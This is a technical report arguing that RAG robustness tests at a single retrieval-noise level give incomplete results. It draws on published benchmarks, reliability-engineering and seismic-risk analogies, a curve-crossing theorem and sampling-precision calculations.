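# Testing retrieval-augmented generation across noise levels: why one fixed level gives only partial insight

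## Retrieval noise and how tests set its level

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component (the retriever) fetches documents to help a language model (the generator) answer a question. Engineers use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at its training data and is unreliable in places. Retrievers make mistakes, so some of the documents they fetch do not support the correct answer. These documents are retrieval noise. Many tests of how well a system copes with noise use a single amount of it. How much we can learn from such a test depends on what the noise consists of, how the testers add it, and what they score.

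### From question to answer

*Magic Mushroom* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, includes the question "Who sings with Shaggy on 'It Wasn't Me'?" The answer is Rikrok, an English-Jamaican singer.

*Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a RAG system finds text related to a question. Before the question arrives, software cuts the source collection into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The retriever then converts the question into a vector too and looks for the nearest chunks. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Power of Noise* with about 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. Their retriever scored a passage d against a question q by the dot product of their vectors, s(q, d) = **q**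 · **d**, and passed on the k highest-scoring passages. The engineer chooses k.

The system then pastes the k documents into the prompt with an instruction and the question. Cuconasu and colleagues instructed the generator to extract a short answer from one of the documents, or to output "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. The generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

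The generator can answer wrongly even without noise. In one of their examples, the prompt held a single document, which stated that Han Solo won the Millennium Falcon from Lando Calrissian. When asked who owned the ship before Han Solo, the generator answered "Han Solo". Testers therefore have to measure the baseline score on clean input rather than assume it is 100%.

### What counts as noise

For the Shaggy question, the retriever might return any of the documents below. The gold and false examples come from Magic Mushroom, and the other two are illustrative. Researchers have not agreed on names for these document types, and one term is especially confusing.

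| Kind of document | Example for the Shaggy question | Name in Zhang and colleagues | Name in Cuconasu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold document | "It Wasn't Me" is a single from the album *Hot Shot*, with vocals by Rikrok | golden | gold |
| Distractor | A passage on Shaggy's earlier album *Boombastic* | inconsequential | distracting |
| False document | "It Wasn't Me" is a collaboration between Shaggy and Sean Paul | distracting | no separate type |
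| Unrelated document | A passage on where Zimbabwe lies | irrelevant | random |

"Distracting" means true but useless in one paper and false in the other, so comparing their results by label compares different things. In this report, a distractor is always an on-topic document that does not support the answer. Zhang and colleagues also have a "low quality" category, which mixes on-topic passages containing errors with thin or badly formatted text.

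The kinds of noise mislead in different ways. When Zhang and colleagues put the false Shaggy document beside the gold one, the system answered "Sean Paul". A distractor can supply a wrong answer even though it contains no false statement about the right one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature where the documents include reports on the 2021 prize. The reports may be entirely correct, but the generator can still take the wrong laureate from them.

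Testers usually create noise documents themselves. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced a test set called RAG-Bench. Its false documents are gold documents with the answer replaced by a wrong name, and its unrelated documents are passages that the retriever returned for other questions.

### Two ways to raise the noise ratio

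The noise ratio is the share of the documents given to the generator that are noise. With k = 10, seven gold documents and three noise documents make a ratio of 30%. Zhang and colleagues set their levels by replacement. They always supply ten documents in their main experiments, so each extra noise document takes the place of a gold one. The alternative, addition, keeps every gold document and adds noise documents, so the input grows.

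If a test keeps g gold documents and adds noise documents to reach a noise ratio r, it must add n = g·r / (1 − r) of them. This number rises steeply as r approaches 100%, which no finite n can reach.

| Noise ratio | Replacement with k = 10 | Addition to ten gold documents | Addition to one gold document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 gold | 10 gold | 1 gold |
| 50% | 5 gold, 5 noise | 10 gold, 10 noise | 1 gold, 1 noise |
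| 80% | 2 gold, 8 noise | 10 gold, 40 noise | 1 gold, 4 noise |
| 90% | 1 gold, 9 noise | 10 gold, 90 noise | 1 gold, 9 noise |
| 100% | 10 noise | impossible | impossible |

Replacement removes evidence, while addition keeps all of it but dilutes it. In the 90% row, however, replacement and addition to a single gold document produce exactly the same input. The replacement test compares that input with ten gold documents and the addition test compares it with one, so the "loss due to noise" is a different quantity in each test even though the generator reads the same text.

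Published tests contain this mismatch. Chen and colleagues used replacement with five documents, so at their highest noise ratio, 80%, one document had the answer and four did not. ChatGPT's accuracy on their English questions fell from 96.33% on clean input to 76.00%. Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used addition, testing one source document alone and then with two or four distractors (67% or 80% noise). At 80%, gpt-5-mini's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 70.7%. The two 80% settings had the same composition by count, but accuracy fell by about twenty points in one and under six in the other. I would not attribute all of that difference to the design, since the models are years apart and Luo and colleagues used whole documents where Chen and colleagues used snippets, but the two 80% figures still come from different kinds of test.

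Replacing gold documents with noise removes less evidence when the gold documents overlap. In the single-hop part of Magic Mushroom, each question depends on one fact, and the ten gold documents are rewordings of one original. Raising the noise from 0% to 90% therefore removes only repetition, and the fact is lost only at 100%. A question that needs two different documents is more sensitive to noise, because it has already lost half its evidence when only one gold document is left.

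In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025) varied missing evidence and added noise separately, using questions that need two, three or four passages and an older generator, Flan-T5-XL. Answers improved as they supplied more of the necessary passages. They then added distractors to the complete set. One distractor cut performance by more than 26% on two-passage questions, 13.5% on three-passage questions and 14.4% on four-passage questions. The noise ratios in these cases were 33%, 25% and 20%. Missing evidence and added noise therefore each lower performance, and a test that replaces necessary passages with distractors measures only their combined effect.

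Replacing gold documents with noise simulates a weaker retriever, which returns fewer gold documents and more noise at the same k. Adding noise is closer to what happens when an engineer raises k to avoid missing evidence, because the extra documents rank lower and are more often noise.

Adding noise documents also makes the input longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. Some of the drop measured in an addition test may therefore come from length rather than noise. Luo and colleagues checked this by adding unrelated documents matched in length to their distractors. With four added documents, gpt-5-mini scored 4.1 points lower with distractors than with unrelated documents. The unrelated documents left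 it close to its clean score, so topic affected this model more than added length did at the lengths tested.

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping total length constant. They started with 20 documents, two to four of which held the evidence, and removed distractors step by step while lengthening the remaining documents with text from the same Wikipedia pages. Most models did better with fewer documents, by 5% to 10% on average, though Qwen2 barely changed. The design also exposes a weakness in the noise ratio, which counts documents and so fell from at least 80% to zero even though most of the text in the prompt remained useless for the question.

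Some papers use yet another definition. *RouteDRAG* (2026), a study of question answering over long documents with text and images, defines the "noise ratio" as the number of added items divided by the number originally retrieved. With ten retrieved items, a ratio of 0.5 adds five more, so a third of the resulting fifteen are added noise. Because the original ten come from a working retriever, they may already include noise, even when the ratio is zero.

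### One level or many

A noise level is the setting of whatever a test varies, such as the noise ratio, the number of distractors or the severity of document corruption. A fixed-noise test measures performance at one level, with or without a clean comparison. A noise sweep repeats the same questions at several levels, and plotting the scores against the levels gives a robustness curve. A fixed-noise test with a clean comparison gives two points on that curve, which is enough to calculate the difference in score but not to determine the curve's shape.

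Chen and colleagues swept noise levels of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80%. *ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as Magic Mushroom, includes both a sweep and a test at the retriever's own noise level. Its main comparison of training methods uses whatever noise the retriever returned, and a separate experiment varies the noise ratio from 0 to 100% with the number of documents fixed at five.

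### What the score measures

The choice of score needs as much care as the choice of noise level. Chen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer word for word. This check takes little compute and is reproducible, but it can fail a right answer that is worded differently. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer 0, 1, 3 or 5 and rescaled the grades to run from 0 to 1. An average score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the answers were perfect, or that every answer was partly right.

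Refusals are harder to score. "I cannot answer" is a failure when the prompt contains a gold document, but it may be the best possible output when the prompt contains only noise. A plain accuracy score gives it zero in both cases. Luo and colleagues mark refusals as wrong, which is fair in their design because the source document is always present. Chen and colleagues use inputs that are all noise and measure the rejection rate, the share of questions the generator declines. Even that rate depends on how refusals are scored. ChatGPT produced the exact refusal sentence it was told to use in 24.67% of the English cases, but counting any wording that amounted to a refusal raised the figure to 45%. Zhang and colleagues report both rejection and correctness at every noise level, so readers can see whether correctness falls because the generator gives more wrong answers or because it refuses more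 often.

A generator that can answer from memory may score well under heavy noise without being good at handling it. Chen and colleagues wrote questions from recent news to limit this. Levy and colleagues ran their questions without documents, and the models scored close to zero. Zhang and colleagues use the no-retrieval answer as a baseline for each question and track three changes: correct answers that get worse once documents arrive (hallucination rate), correct answers that turn into refusals (confusion rate), and wrong answers that improve (rectification rate). On a robustness curve, the no-retrieval score is a horizontal line, and wherever the curve falls below it, the system would have done better without retrieval.

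### Three readings of "partial insights"

Zhang and colleagues found that correctness fell slowly up to about half noise and quickly beyond that. They then remarked that evaluating robustness at a fixed noise level "provides only partial insights". They do not define "partial", and the remark can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The mildest reading is that a fixed-noise test doesn't show how much accuracy a system loses at other noise levels. Suppose a system scores 85% on clean input and 80% at a noise ratio of 30%. A straight line through those points gives 75% at a ratio of 60%, but the test provides no evidence that the decline is linear. This reading would be wrong if all systems had curves of the same known shape, because one clean score and one noisy score would then be enough to calculate the scores at other levels.

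A stronger reading is that the ranking of systems may change with the noise level. Someone choosing between two products may not care about the exact loss as long as the better product stays better. The ranking changes only if the systems' performance curves cross. For example, a system that relies less on its documents might trail when they are mostly good and lead when they are mostly bad. Curves can bend sharply without crossing, so evidence for an unknown loss is not evidence for an unstable ranking. Zhang and colleagues report that the best combination of generator and noise-filtering method differed between two mixes, but the mixes had the same share of gold documents and differed in the kind of noise.

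On the most demanding reading, the claim is that nobody can infer from a fixed-noise test how reliable a system will be in use. Engineers define reliability as the probability of working under stated conditions, so it depends on which noise levels the system meets. If A(r) is its accuracy at noise ratio r, and p(r) is the share of users' questions that arrive with that ratio, then the share it answers correctly is the sum of p(r) × A(r) over all levels. A sweep measures A, but p has to come from observing real retrievers. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues find that the mix of documents varies with the subject, the retriever and the number of passages retrieved, and they criticise benchmarks with a fixed mix for this reason. Their objection also applies to a sweep if its levels are ones that users never meet or its noise is of a kind that their retriever never returns.

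## The reliability argument for testing over a range

Zhang and colleagues supported their remark about fixed noise levels only with the shape of their curves. Reliability engineers worked out an argument for the same point, for machine parts and buildings, well before RAG existed.

### Reliability under a varying load

*RELIABILITY*, a short NASA note by Tim Adams, gives the engineering definition of reliability as the probability that an item will do a given job without failing, for a given time and under given conditions. Time can sometimes be left out. For example, a car starter either works or fails each time the driver turns the key, so engineers count demands on it rather than hours. A question put to a RAG system is the same sort of demand.

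A reliability statement always depends on conditions. *What is Reliability?* (Adams, 2024) gives environment and loads as examples, and for a RAG system, retrieval noise is a load. "80% correct at a noise ratio of 30%" is therefore a valid reliability statement, but it applies only to users whose questions all come with 30% noise.

Adams's note gives an example of how comparing products by one number can mislead a buyer. Two manufacturers sell a part with an average life of 100 hours. The first part's lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, and the second's follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 hours. For a ten-hour mission, the first part has a reliability of 0.905 and the second 0.988, so the second is the better buy. Adams adds that the two become equally reliable on some longer mission. With these figures, that happens at about 121 hours, and the first part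 is more reliable on missions longer than that.

The stress-strength model deals with loads that vary from one use to the next. It treats a component's strength and the stress on it as random quantities, and defines reliability as the probability that strength exceeds stress. *Interference Theory for Stress and Strength*, a set of course notes from Auburn University, writes this as R = P(Y > X), where Y is strength and X is stress. The model is still in use, and *Optimal Designs in Multicomponent Stress Strength Reliability for the Unit Generalized Rayleigh* (2026) applies it to systems with spare components.

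Averages are not enough to calculate that probability. A cable might hold 150 kg on average, under loads that average 100 kg. Its safety factor, strength divided by load, is 1.5. If strength and load both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10 kg, the load exceeds the strength about once in 5,000 uses. With standard deviations of 30 kg, the cable fails about once in eight uses, even though the safety factor is still 1.5. Adams also warns in the slides that a safety factor does not capture the uncertainty in stress and strength.

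### How earthquake engineers gave up a single level

Earthquake engineers made a version of this argument about American building codes. *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States* (Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues, 2007) describes the maps engineers used to determine how much shaking to design for. Over most of the country, the mapped value was the shaking that local earthquakes had a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years. If every building there collapsed whenever shaking exceeded its mapped value, and only then, every building would have had the same 2% chance of collapse in 50 years.

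Buildings do not behave like that. Construction quality varies, and two earthquakes of equal strength can shake a building in different ways. Luco and colleagues therefore used a fragility curve, which gives the probability of collapse at each strength of shaking. They set it at 10% for the mapped value, with a wide spread around that. Seismologists supply the other half of the calculation, a hazard curve, which gives the probability that shaking at a site exceeds each strength in a year. The two combine in what engineers call the risk integral:

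P(collapse) = ∫ P(shaking > c) · f(c) dc

Here c is a possible collapse capacity of the building, and f(c) is how likely that capacity is. For each capacity, the engineer uses the hazard curve to find how often shaking exceeds it, multiplies that frequency by f(c), and adds up the products.

Luco and colleagues did this for a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and one near Memphis. The mapped values were almost the same, at 1.38 g and 1.29 g (g is the acceleration of gravity), but the probabilities of collapse in 50 years were 1.1% and 0.7%. Nearly all of this difference came from the shapes of the two hazard curves away from the point the map used. To bring both sites to 1%, the mapped value had to rise by 4% for the Bay Area and fall by 19% for Memphis. Elsewhere in the country, the collapse probabilities of buildings designed to the maps differed by almost a factor of four.

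The national standard changed accordingly. Luco (2011), in *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7*, explains that the old maps were based on one selected point on each hazard curve, while the new ones are based on all the points, with a target of 1% collapse risk in 50 years.

A fixed-noise RAG test resembles the old maps, but it simplifies a different curve. The maps took one point from the hazard curve, which describes the load, while the test takes one point from the robustness curve, which describes the system. The integral needs both curves, so reducing either one to a single point makes the result unreliable.

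A curve can also mislead when it is applied to conditions it wasn't built for. According to *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (2015), the generic fragility curve behind the new seismic design maps may understate the risk where the tectonic setting differs much from the one it was built for. A robustness curve can likewise understate the risk of failure when the mix of noise differs from the one used in testing.

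### The weighted sum

The sum at the end of the last section combines the same two ingredients for RAG. With R(x) for the robustness curve and p(x) for the noise distribution (the share of questions that arrive at each level x), it reads

reliability = Σ R(x) · p(x)

This is the stress-strength formula with noise as the stress.

In the engineering version, each component has a breaking point, surviving every load below it and failing under every load above it. A generator may not have such a point. It might fail with three noise documents and succeed with five because the five happened to be less misleading. The sum is still valid in that case, since it uses only the share of correct answers at each level.

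The assumption in the Auburn notes that stress and strength are independent causes more trouble. In a RAG system they probably are not, because an obscure question is likely to retrieve poor documents and is also one the generator cannot answer from memory. A sweep tests every question, including easy ones, at every noise level, so its R(x) at high noise may be higher than the accuracy on the questions that actually meet that much noise in use. The weighted sum would then be too high. Testers can reduce the problem by measuring R and p separately for easy and hard questions.

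What does a test at the average noise level get wrong? If the curve is a straight line, R(x) = a − bx, nothing. The weighted sum is

Σ (a − bx) · p(x) = a − b · (average x)

which is exactly the accuracy at the average level. For a smooth curve that bends, the standard approximation is

reliability ≈ R(average x) + ½ · R″ · Var(x)

where R″ measures how sharply the curve bends at the average level and Var(x) is the variance of the noise. The error is a product, so it vanishes if either factor is zero. A curve that falls slowly and then quickly has a negative R″, and a test at the average level then overstates reliability. (An S-shaped curve can bend both ways and cancel its own errors, but nobody should count on that.)

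### Two models with the same average noise

Published scores show how large this error can be. Zhang and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B, two open-weight models of similar size, as plain RAG generators with no noise filter. The figures are average correctness on single-hop questions, in per cent.

| Noise ratio | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
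| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84.3 | 83.8 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 81.9 | 81.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 28.9 |

Qwen leads by 4.8 points when noise is fixed at 50%. Noise could also vary between questions and still average 50%. The next table shows the weighted sums for this case, with half the questions at each of two noise levels.

| How the noise arrives | Qwen-2.5 72B | Llama-3.1 70B | Leader |
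|---|---|---|---|
| Every question at 50% | 79.8 | 75.0 | Qwen by 4.8 |
| Half at 30%, half at 70% | 78.6 | 72.9 | Qwen by 5.7 |
| Half at 10%, half at 90% | 68.0 | 69.9 | Llama by 1.9 |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 49.3 | 55.4 | Llama by 6.1 |

In the last row, half the questions get perfect retrieval and half get only noise. For that mix, the fixed test overstates Qwen's reliability by about 30 points and Llama's by about 20, and would lead to choosing the wrong model. In the second row, it is off by only a point or two, because both curves are fairly straight between 30% and 70%.

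The last row is an extreme case, but it could occur. For a question that depends on one fact, a retriever may find the right page and several passages that repeat the fact, or it may miss the page altogether. Most such questions would then have either very low or very high noise, and few would be near the average.

Llama's advantage at the noisy end may come from memory. Without any documents, it scored 54.8, against 41.2 for Qwen. On inputs that were all noise, Qwen declined to answer 45.3% of the time and Llama 16.8%. Someone who prefers a refusal to a wrong answer might give refusals partial credit. If a refusal on an all-noise input were worth about 43% of a correct answer, the two models would tie in the last row. Which model wins therefore depends on how refusals are scored, which illustrates the point in Adams's note that one person's success can be another's failure.

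### How far the order can reverse

A single pair of models whose curves cross could be an exception. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) proved a general result about classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. Their robustness curves plot errors rather than accuracy. The value at size ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some change of size ε or less, so the curve never falls as ε increases.

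The theorem applies to any two finite sets of test levels, all greater than zero, that have no level in common. For any such pair of sets, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier makes fewer errors at every level in the first set and the other makes fewer errors at every level in the second.

The proof is by construction, as a small case illustrates. Let the first set be levels 1 and 3 and the second set levels 2 and 4. Inputs are points on a line. Classifier A puts its boundary at −4 and classifier B at +4. One class lies entirely to the left of −4 and the other entirely to the right of +4, so both classifiers are perfect on unchanged inputs. A point just left of −4 is close to A's boundary but more than 8 units from B's. For changes of up to 4 units, only A can misclassify points on the left, and only B can misclassify points on the right.

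That lets us freely choose when each classifier picks up errors. One ninth of the data lies 0.5 units from A's boundary, two ninths 1.5 units from B's, two ninths 2.5 units from A's, and two ninths 3.5 units from B's. The remaining two ninths lie too far from both boundaries to matter.

| Size of change | Errors of A | Errors of B | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 0 | B |
| 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 | A |
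| 3 | 3/9 | 2/9 | B |
| 4 | 3/9 | 4/9 | A |

The leading system changes at every step. With n levels in each set, the same construction needs 4n + 1 equal portions of data, and the gap at each level is one portion.

This existence proof does not show how often real systems behave this way, though Risse and colleagues also found crossings among real image classifiers. How strongly it supports testing RAG over a range of noise levels depends on what one assumes about the curves.

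The theorem still holds under the assumption that accuracy never rises with noise, because its curves already have that property. But the assumption limits the size of the reversals. To go from g points ahead to g points behind, a system must lose 2g points more than its rival, so two systems that each lose 20 points over the whole range can reverse a ten-point lead at most twice. In the theorem's construction, with ten levels in each set, the gap is only 1/41, or 2.4 points, which many tests could not detect.

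RAG curves do not always stay within even this limit. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1 70B's score on multi-hop questions, which need more than one document, rose from 90.9 with no noise to 92.3 at 60% noise.

Assuming smoothness alone helps little, because a step-shaped accuracy curve can be smoothed without changing its values at the tested levels. A limit on how steeply accuracy can fall helps more. If accuracy could never fall by more than one point for each point of noise, a system could lose at most ten points to its rival between two levels ten points apart, which is enough to turn a five-point lead into a five-point deficit. But Qwen lost 38 points between 90% and 100% noise, so a limit that fits the published data would be loose.

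The theorem would fail if accuracy curves never crossed, because one noisy test would then settle the systems' order at every noise level. This would happen if, for example, every system's accuracy were the same declining function multiplied by its own constant. But to assume that curves never cross is to assume the point in dispute, and the two rows above contradict it.

The theorem also limits what a sweep can show. If the first set is the levels a sweep tested and the second is the levels in between, the models' order could in principle reverse at every skipped level. Monotone curves limit this possibility, because each missing score must then lie between the scores on either side. At 40% noise, Qwen must then score between 79.8 and 82.9 and Llama between 75.0 and 77.5, so Qwen leads there too. Ten documents allow only eleven noise ratios, and Zhang and colleagues skipped four of them.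 Setting sampling error aside, these bounds show that Qwen leads at 20% and 40%, nearly settle the order at 60%, and leave it open at 80%.

### When one level is enough

An engineer might object that a system whose noise is known and steady doesn't need testing over a range. If a company's retriever returns about three noise documents in ten for nearly every question, a test at 30% is the right test. The approximation above supports this objection, since the error is small when the variance is small, whatever the curve's shape.

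How small the spread in noise must be for a single-level test to suffice depends on where the system operates. When Qwen's questions are split evenly between 30% and 70% noise, the standard deviation is 20 points and a test at the average level is off by 1.3 points. If a third of the questions are instead at 70% and two thirds at 100%, the average is 90% and the standard deviation is only about 14 points. But the weighted sum is 34.2, while a fixed test at 90% gives 52.2. The error is now 18 points because the curve bends sharply near 90%. An engineer who has tested only one level cannot know which case applies, and would need to know something about the curve before using the objection to justify not measuring it.

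A better way to avoid a sweep is to test the whole system on a random sample of users' questions, with whatever documents the retriever returns. The noise then varies as it does in use, and the share of correct answers estimates the weighted sum without separate measurements of R or p. Few methods are better for testing one system in one deployment.

Its weakness is that the result applies only to that deployment. If the company changes its retriever, or its users start asking about something else, p changes and the old result no longer applies. If the engineer has a robustness curve, they can apply new weights to the same R(x), much as Luco and colleagues combined one kind of fragility curve with the hazard at two sites. This works as long as the new noise is similar in kind to the noise in the sweep.

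### What a sweep costs in precision

Suppose a tester can collect 3,500 answers from each system. If accuracy is near 50% and all the answers come from one noise level, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 · √(0.25 / 3,500), or about ±1.7 points. If the tester splits the answers evenly across seven levels, each level has 500 answers and a margin of about ±4.4 points.

Splitting 3,500 separate questions per model across seven noise levels leaves 500 at each, which makes each comparison less precise. Qwen's 4.8-point lead at 50% noise would stand out if all 3,500 were asked at that level, where the margin on the difference would be about ±2.0 points. With 500, the margin is about ±5.2 points, and the lead could be due to chance. A sweep with too few questions per level may give seven scores that are all too imprecise to support a conclusion.

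This loss of precision affects each separate score much more than their average. If all 3,500 questions are different and the seven levels count equally, the margin on the mean is again ±1.7 at worst. If only two levels have any weight, as in the half-clean, half-noise case, the margin is about ±3.1, because the other 2,500 answers don't count towards the mean. A tester with a rough idea of p should therefore collect more answers at the common levels.

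Reusing the same questions at every noise level recovers some precision when comparing levels. Some questions are hard at any level, and their difficulty cancels out when the tester looks only at which answers changed. Suppose a tester runs 500 questions at two levels, and the extra noise turns 60 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Accuracy drops by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. With 500 different questions at each level, the margin would be about ±6.2 points. Reusing questions also makes comparisons between two systems more precise, but a fixed-noise test can do this too.

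Reusing the same questions at every noise level makes the average over levels less precise, because seven answers to one question contain less information about questions in general than answers to seven questions. If the correlation between levels were 0.6, the average over seven levels would have a margin of about ±3.6 with 500 reused questions, against ±1.7 with 3,500 different ones. Reuse is better suited to finding the shape of the curve than its height. It may still be the sensible choice in practice, because writing a question and checking its gold and noise documents usually takes more work than generating another answer.

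Fitting a curve also recovers precision, because the estimate at each level then draws on data from the others. With 500 answers at each of the seven levels Zhang and colleagues used, and different questions at each level, a fitted straight line has a margin of about ±1.7 in the middle and ±2.8 at the ends. More flexible curves gain less precision, but one with three adjustable numbers instead of two still has a typical margin of about ±2.9, compared with ±4.4 for a single level on its own.

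All of this assumes that the fitted curve has the right shape. A straight line fitted to Qwen's seven scores gives 67.3 at 50% noise, where the model scored 79.8, and 39.9 at 100%, where it scored 14.2. And if the curve were straight, a single test at the average noise level would have been enough. A tester who expects a bend needs to fit a curve that can follow it and to test at closely spaced noise levels around it.

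The crossing between Qwen and Llama holds up when sampling error is taken into account. Zhang and colleagues' public test set has 1,584 single-hop questions, and they averaged three runs. Averaging reduces random variation from the generator and the document draw, but it does not add questions. If we count each question once and treat the two models' errors as independent, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is at most about ±3.5 points at any of the seven noise levels. Qwen's leads at 50% and 70% noise (4.8 and 5.9 points) exceed this margin, as do Llama's at 90% and 100% (6.6 and 14.7 points), but Qwen's 2.4-point lead on clean input does not.

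### Choosing a summary number

Readers want one figure per system, but a sweep produces seven. Several ways of combining the seven into one are in use or easy to imagine, and they give conflicting results for these two models.

| Summary | Qwen-2.5 72B | Llama-3.1 70B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, 0% to 100% | 72.7 | 70.7 | Qwen |
| Plain average of the seven scores | 67.3 | 67.3 | tie |
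| Worst level | 14.2 | 28.9 | Llama |
| Points lost per ten points of noise (fitted line) | 5.5 | 4.1 | Llama |
| Weighted mean, half at 0% and half at 100% | 49.3 | 55.4 | Llama |

The area under the curve is the average height, over the whole range, of the straight lines joining neighbouring scores. It is therefore a weighted mean too, one that treats every noise ratio as equally likely. Few retrievers can be expected to produce every noise ratio equally often. The area also hides the point where the curves cross, so a reader who saw only 72.7 and 70.7 would conclude that Qwen is slightly better throughout.

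The two models tie exactly on the plain average. Zhang and colleagues' noise levels are closer together at the two ends of the range, so the plain average gives extra weight to clean input and to nearly pure noise. This uneven spacing is enough to erase a two-point lead.

Worst-level accuracy guarantees a minimum reliability for any mixture of the tested levels, even when p is unknown. But it is very pessimistic, and it depends heavily on where the sweep stops. If Zhang and colleagues had stopped at 70% noise, the worst scores would have been 74.2 and 68.3, and Qwen would have had the higher one.

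*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses a slope to summarise how AI agents' performance declines as tasks get longer. A slope shows how fast accuracy falls but not where it started, so a system that stayed at 10% accuracy throughout would have the best possible slope.

The weighted mean is the only entry in the table that estimates what a user would experience, and it is preferable when p is available. Reports that use it should state the weights and show the curve beside it so that readers can apply their own.

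When p is not available, testers can work out which values of p would change the decision. Suppose that each question gets either perfect retrieval or only noise, and let q be the share that gets only noise. Qwen's lead is then 2.4 · (1 − q) − 14.7 · q, which reaches zero at q = 0.14. Llama is therefore the better choice for a buyer who expects the retriever to fail completely on more than about one question in seven. At q = 0.2, the average noise ratio is 20% and Llama leads by a point, although Qwen leads in the fixed tests at both 10% and 30%.

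## RAG tests at one setting, and a replication that changed the setting

Finding the noise level at which Llama overtakes Qwen required scores from both ends of the noise range. Tests at a single noise level cannot find such a crossover, but they have found large failures, and one level is enough for some purposes.

### Fixed amounts of three kinds of noise

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark that combines eleven existing test sets. Three test RAG, and the others test reasoning, tool use and alignment (for instance, whether a model shows social bias). Each model answers the same 2,766 questions under four conditions: with clean input, 100 unrelated documents, 20 unrelated chat histories, or "hard negatives", which are texts that look useful for the question but are not. In RAG, hard negatives amount to distractors.

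Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 77.8 on clean input, 70.8 with unrelated documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. These are harmonic means (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals), so the lowest scores dominate them. The paper's most dramatic figure, an 80.6% drop for the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is largely due to this choice. The model's score on one tool-use set fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which alone pulls the harmonic mean down to 6.3. Ordinary averages of the same eleven pairs of scores fall by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8.

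For retrieval, the three RAG sets are more informative than the overall average. The table gives the ordinary mean of their scores for the four largest models.

| Model | Clean | Unrelated documents | Unrelated chats | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 74.5 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 45.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.1 | 67.1 | 64.7 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.1 | 53.7 | 62.8 | 57.3 |

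A hundred unrelated documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score by only two points here, while hard negatives lowered it by 34. Gemini-2.5-Pro leads gpt-oss-120b by about five points on clean input and trails it by 13 with hard negatives. One clean score and one noisy score per model therefore show that the order of two models can reverse, but not how many hard negatives it takes. Someone whose retriever usually returns one or two hard negatives would not know which model to choose.

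The scoring is also generous. Lee and colleagues estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts is right on every set except the tool-use ones, with k = 8 where the original benchmark did not specify a number. A generator that is right on 30% of attempts would score 94% over eight independent attempts, so a user who asks once should expect lower accuracy than the scores in the table.

NoisyBench includes one experiment that varies the number of distractors, from zero to ten hard negatives per question. The experiment measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next token, rather than accuracy. Entropy rose steadily with more hard negatives. An uncertain model can still give the right answer, so this result does not show where accuracy starts to fall, or whether it falls gradually or all at once.

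### A level chosen from the bend in the curve

An older benchmark, NoiserBench, covers more kinds of noise. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines seven types and converts every question to multiple choice, with the correct answer, two false ones and "Uncertain" as the options. Given only gold documents, Llama3-8B averaged 86.6% and Qwen2-7B 86.5%. The table shows how many points each type of noise added or removed.

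| Type of noise | What it consists of | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | False documents | −41.0 | −52.5 |
| Supportive | On-topic documents without the answer | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Orthographic | Spelling errors | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Semantic | Off-topic documents | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Datatype | Web links or code mixed into the text | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Illegal sentence | Strings of random words | +3.3 | +1.7 |
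| Prior | A false premise in the question | separate test | separate test |

Software created the spelling errors by inserting, deleting, substituting and swapping characters. Wu and colleagues set the noise ratio, which here refers to characters rather than documents, at 0.3 for the main results. They explain in an appendix that they chose this default because four models had particular trouble above it. That is a reasonable way to pick a single level, but it puts the main test just before the damage gets worse. The loss of 2.6 points was measured where the damage is still mild, so a reader who sees only the main table could conclude that spelling errors hardly matter.

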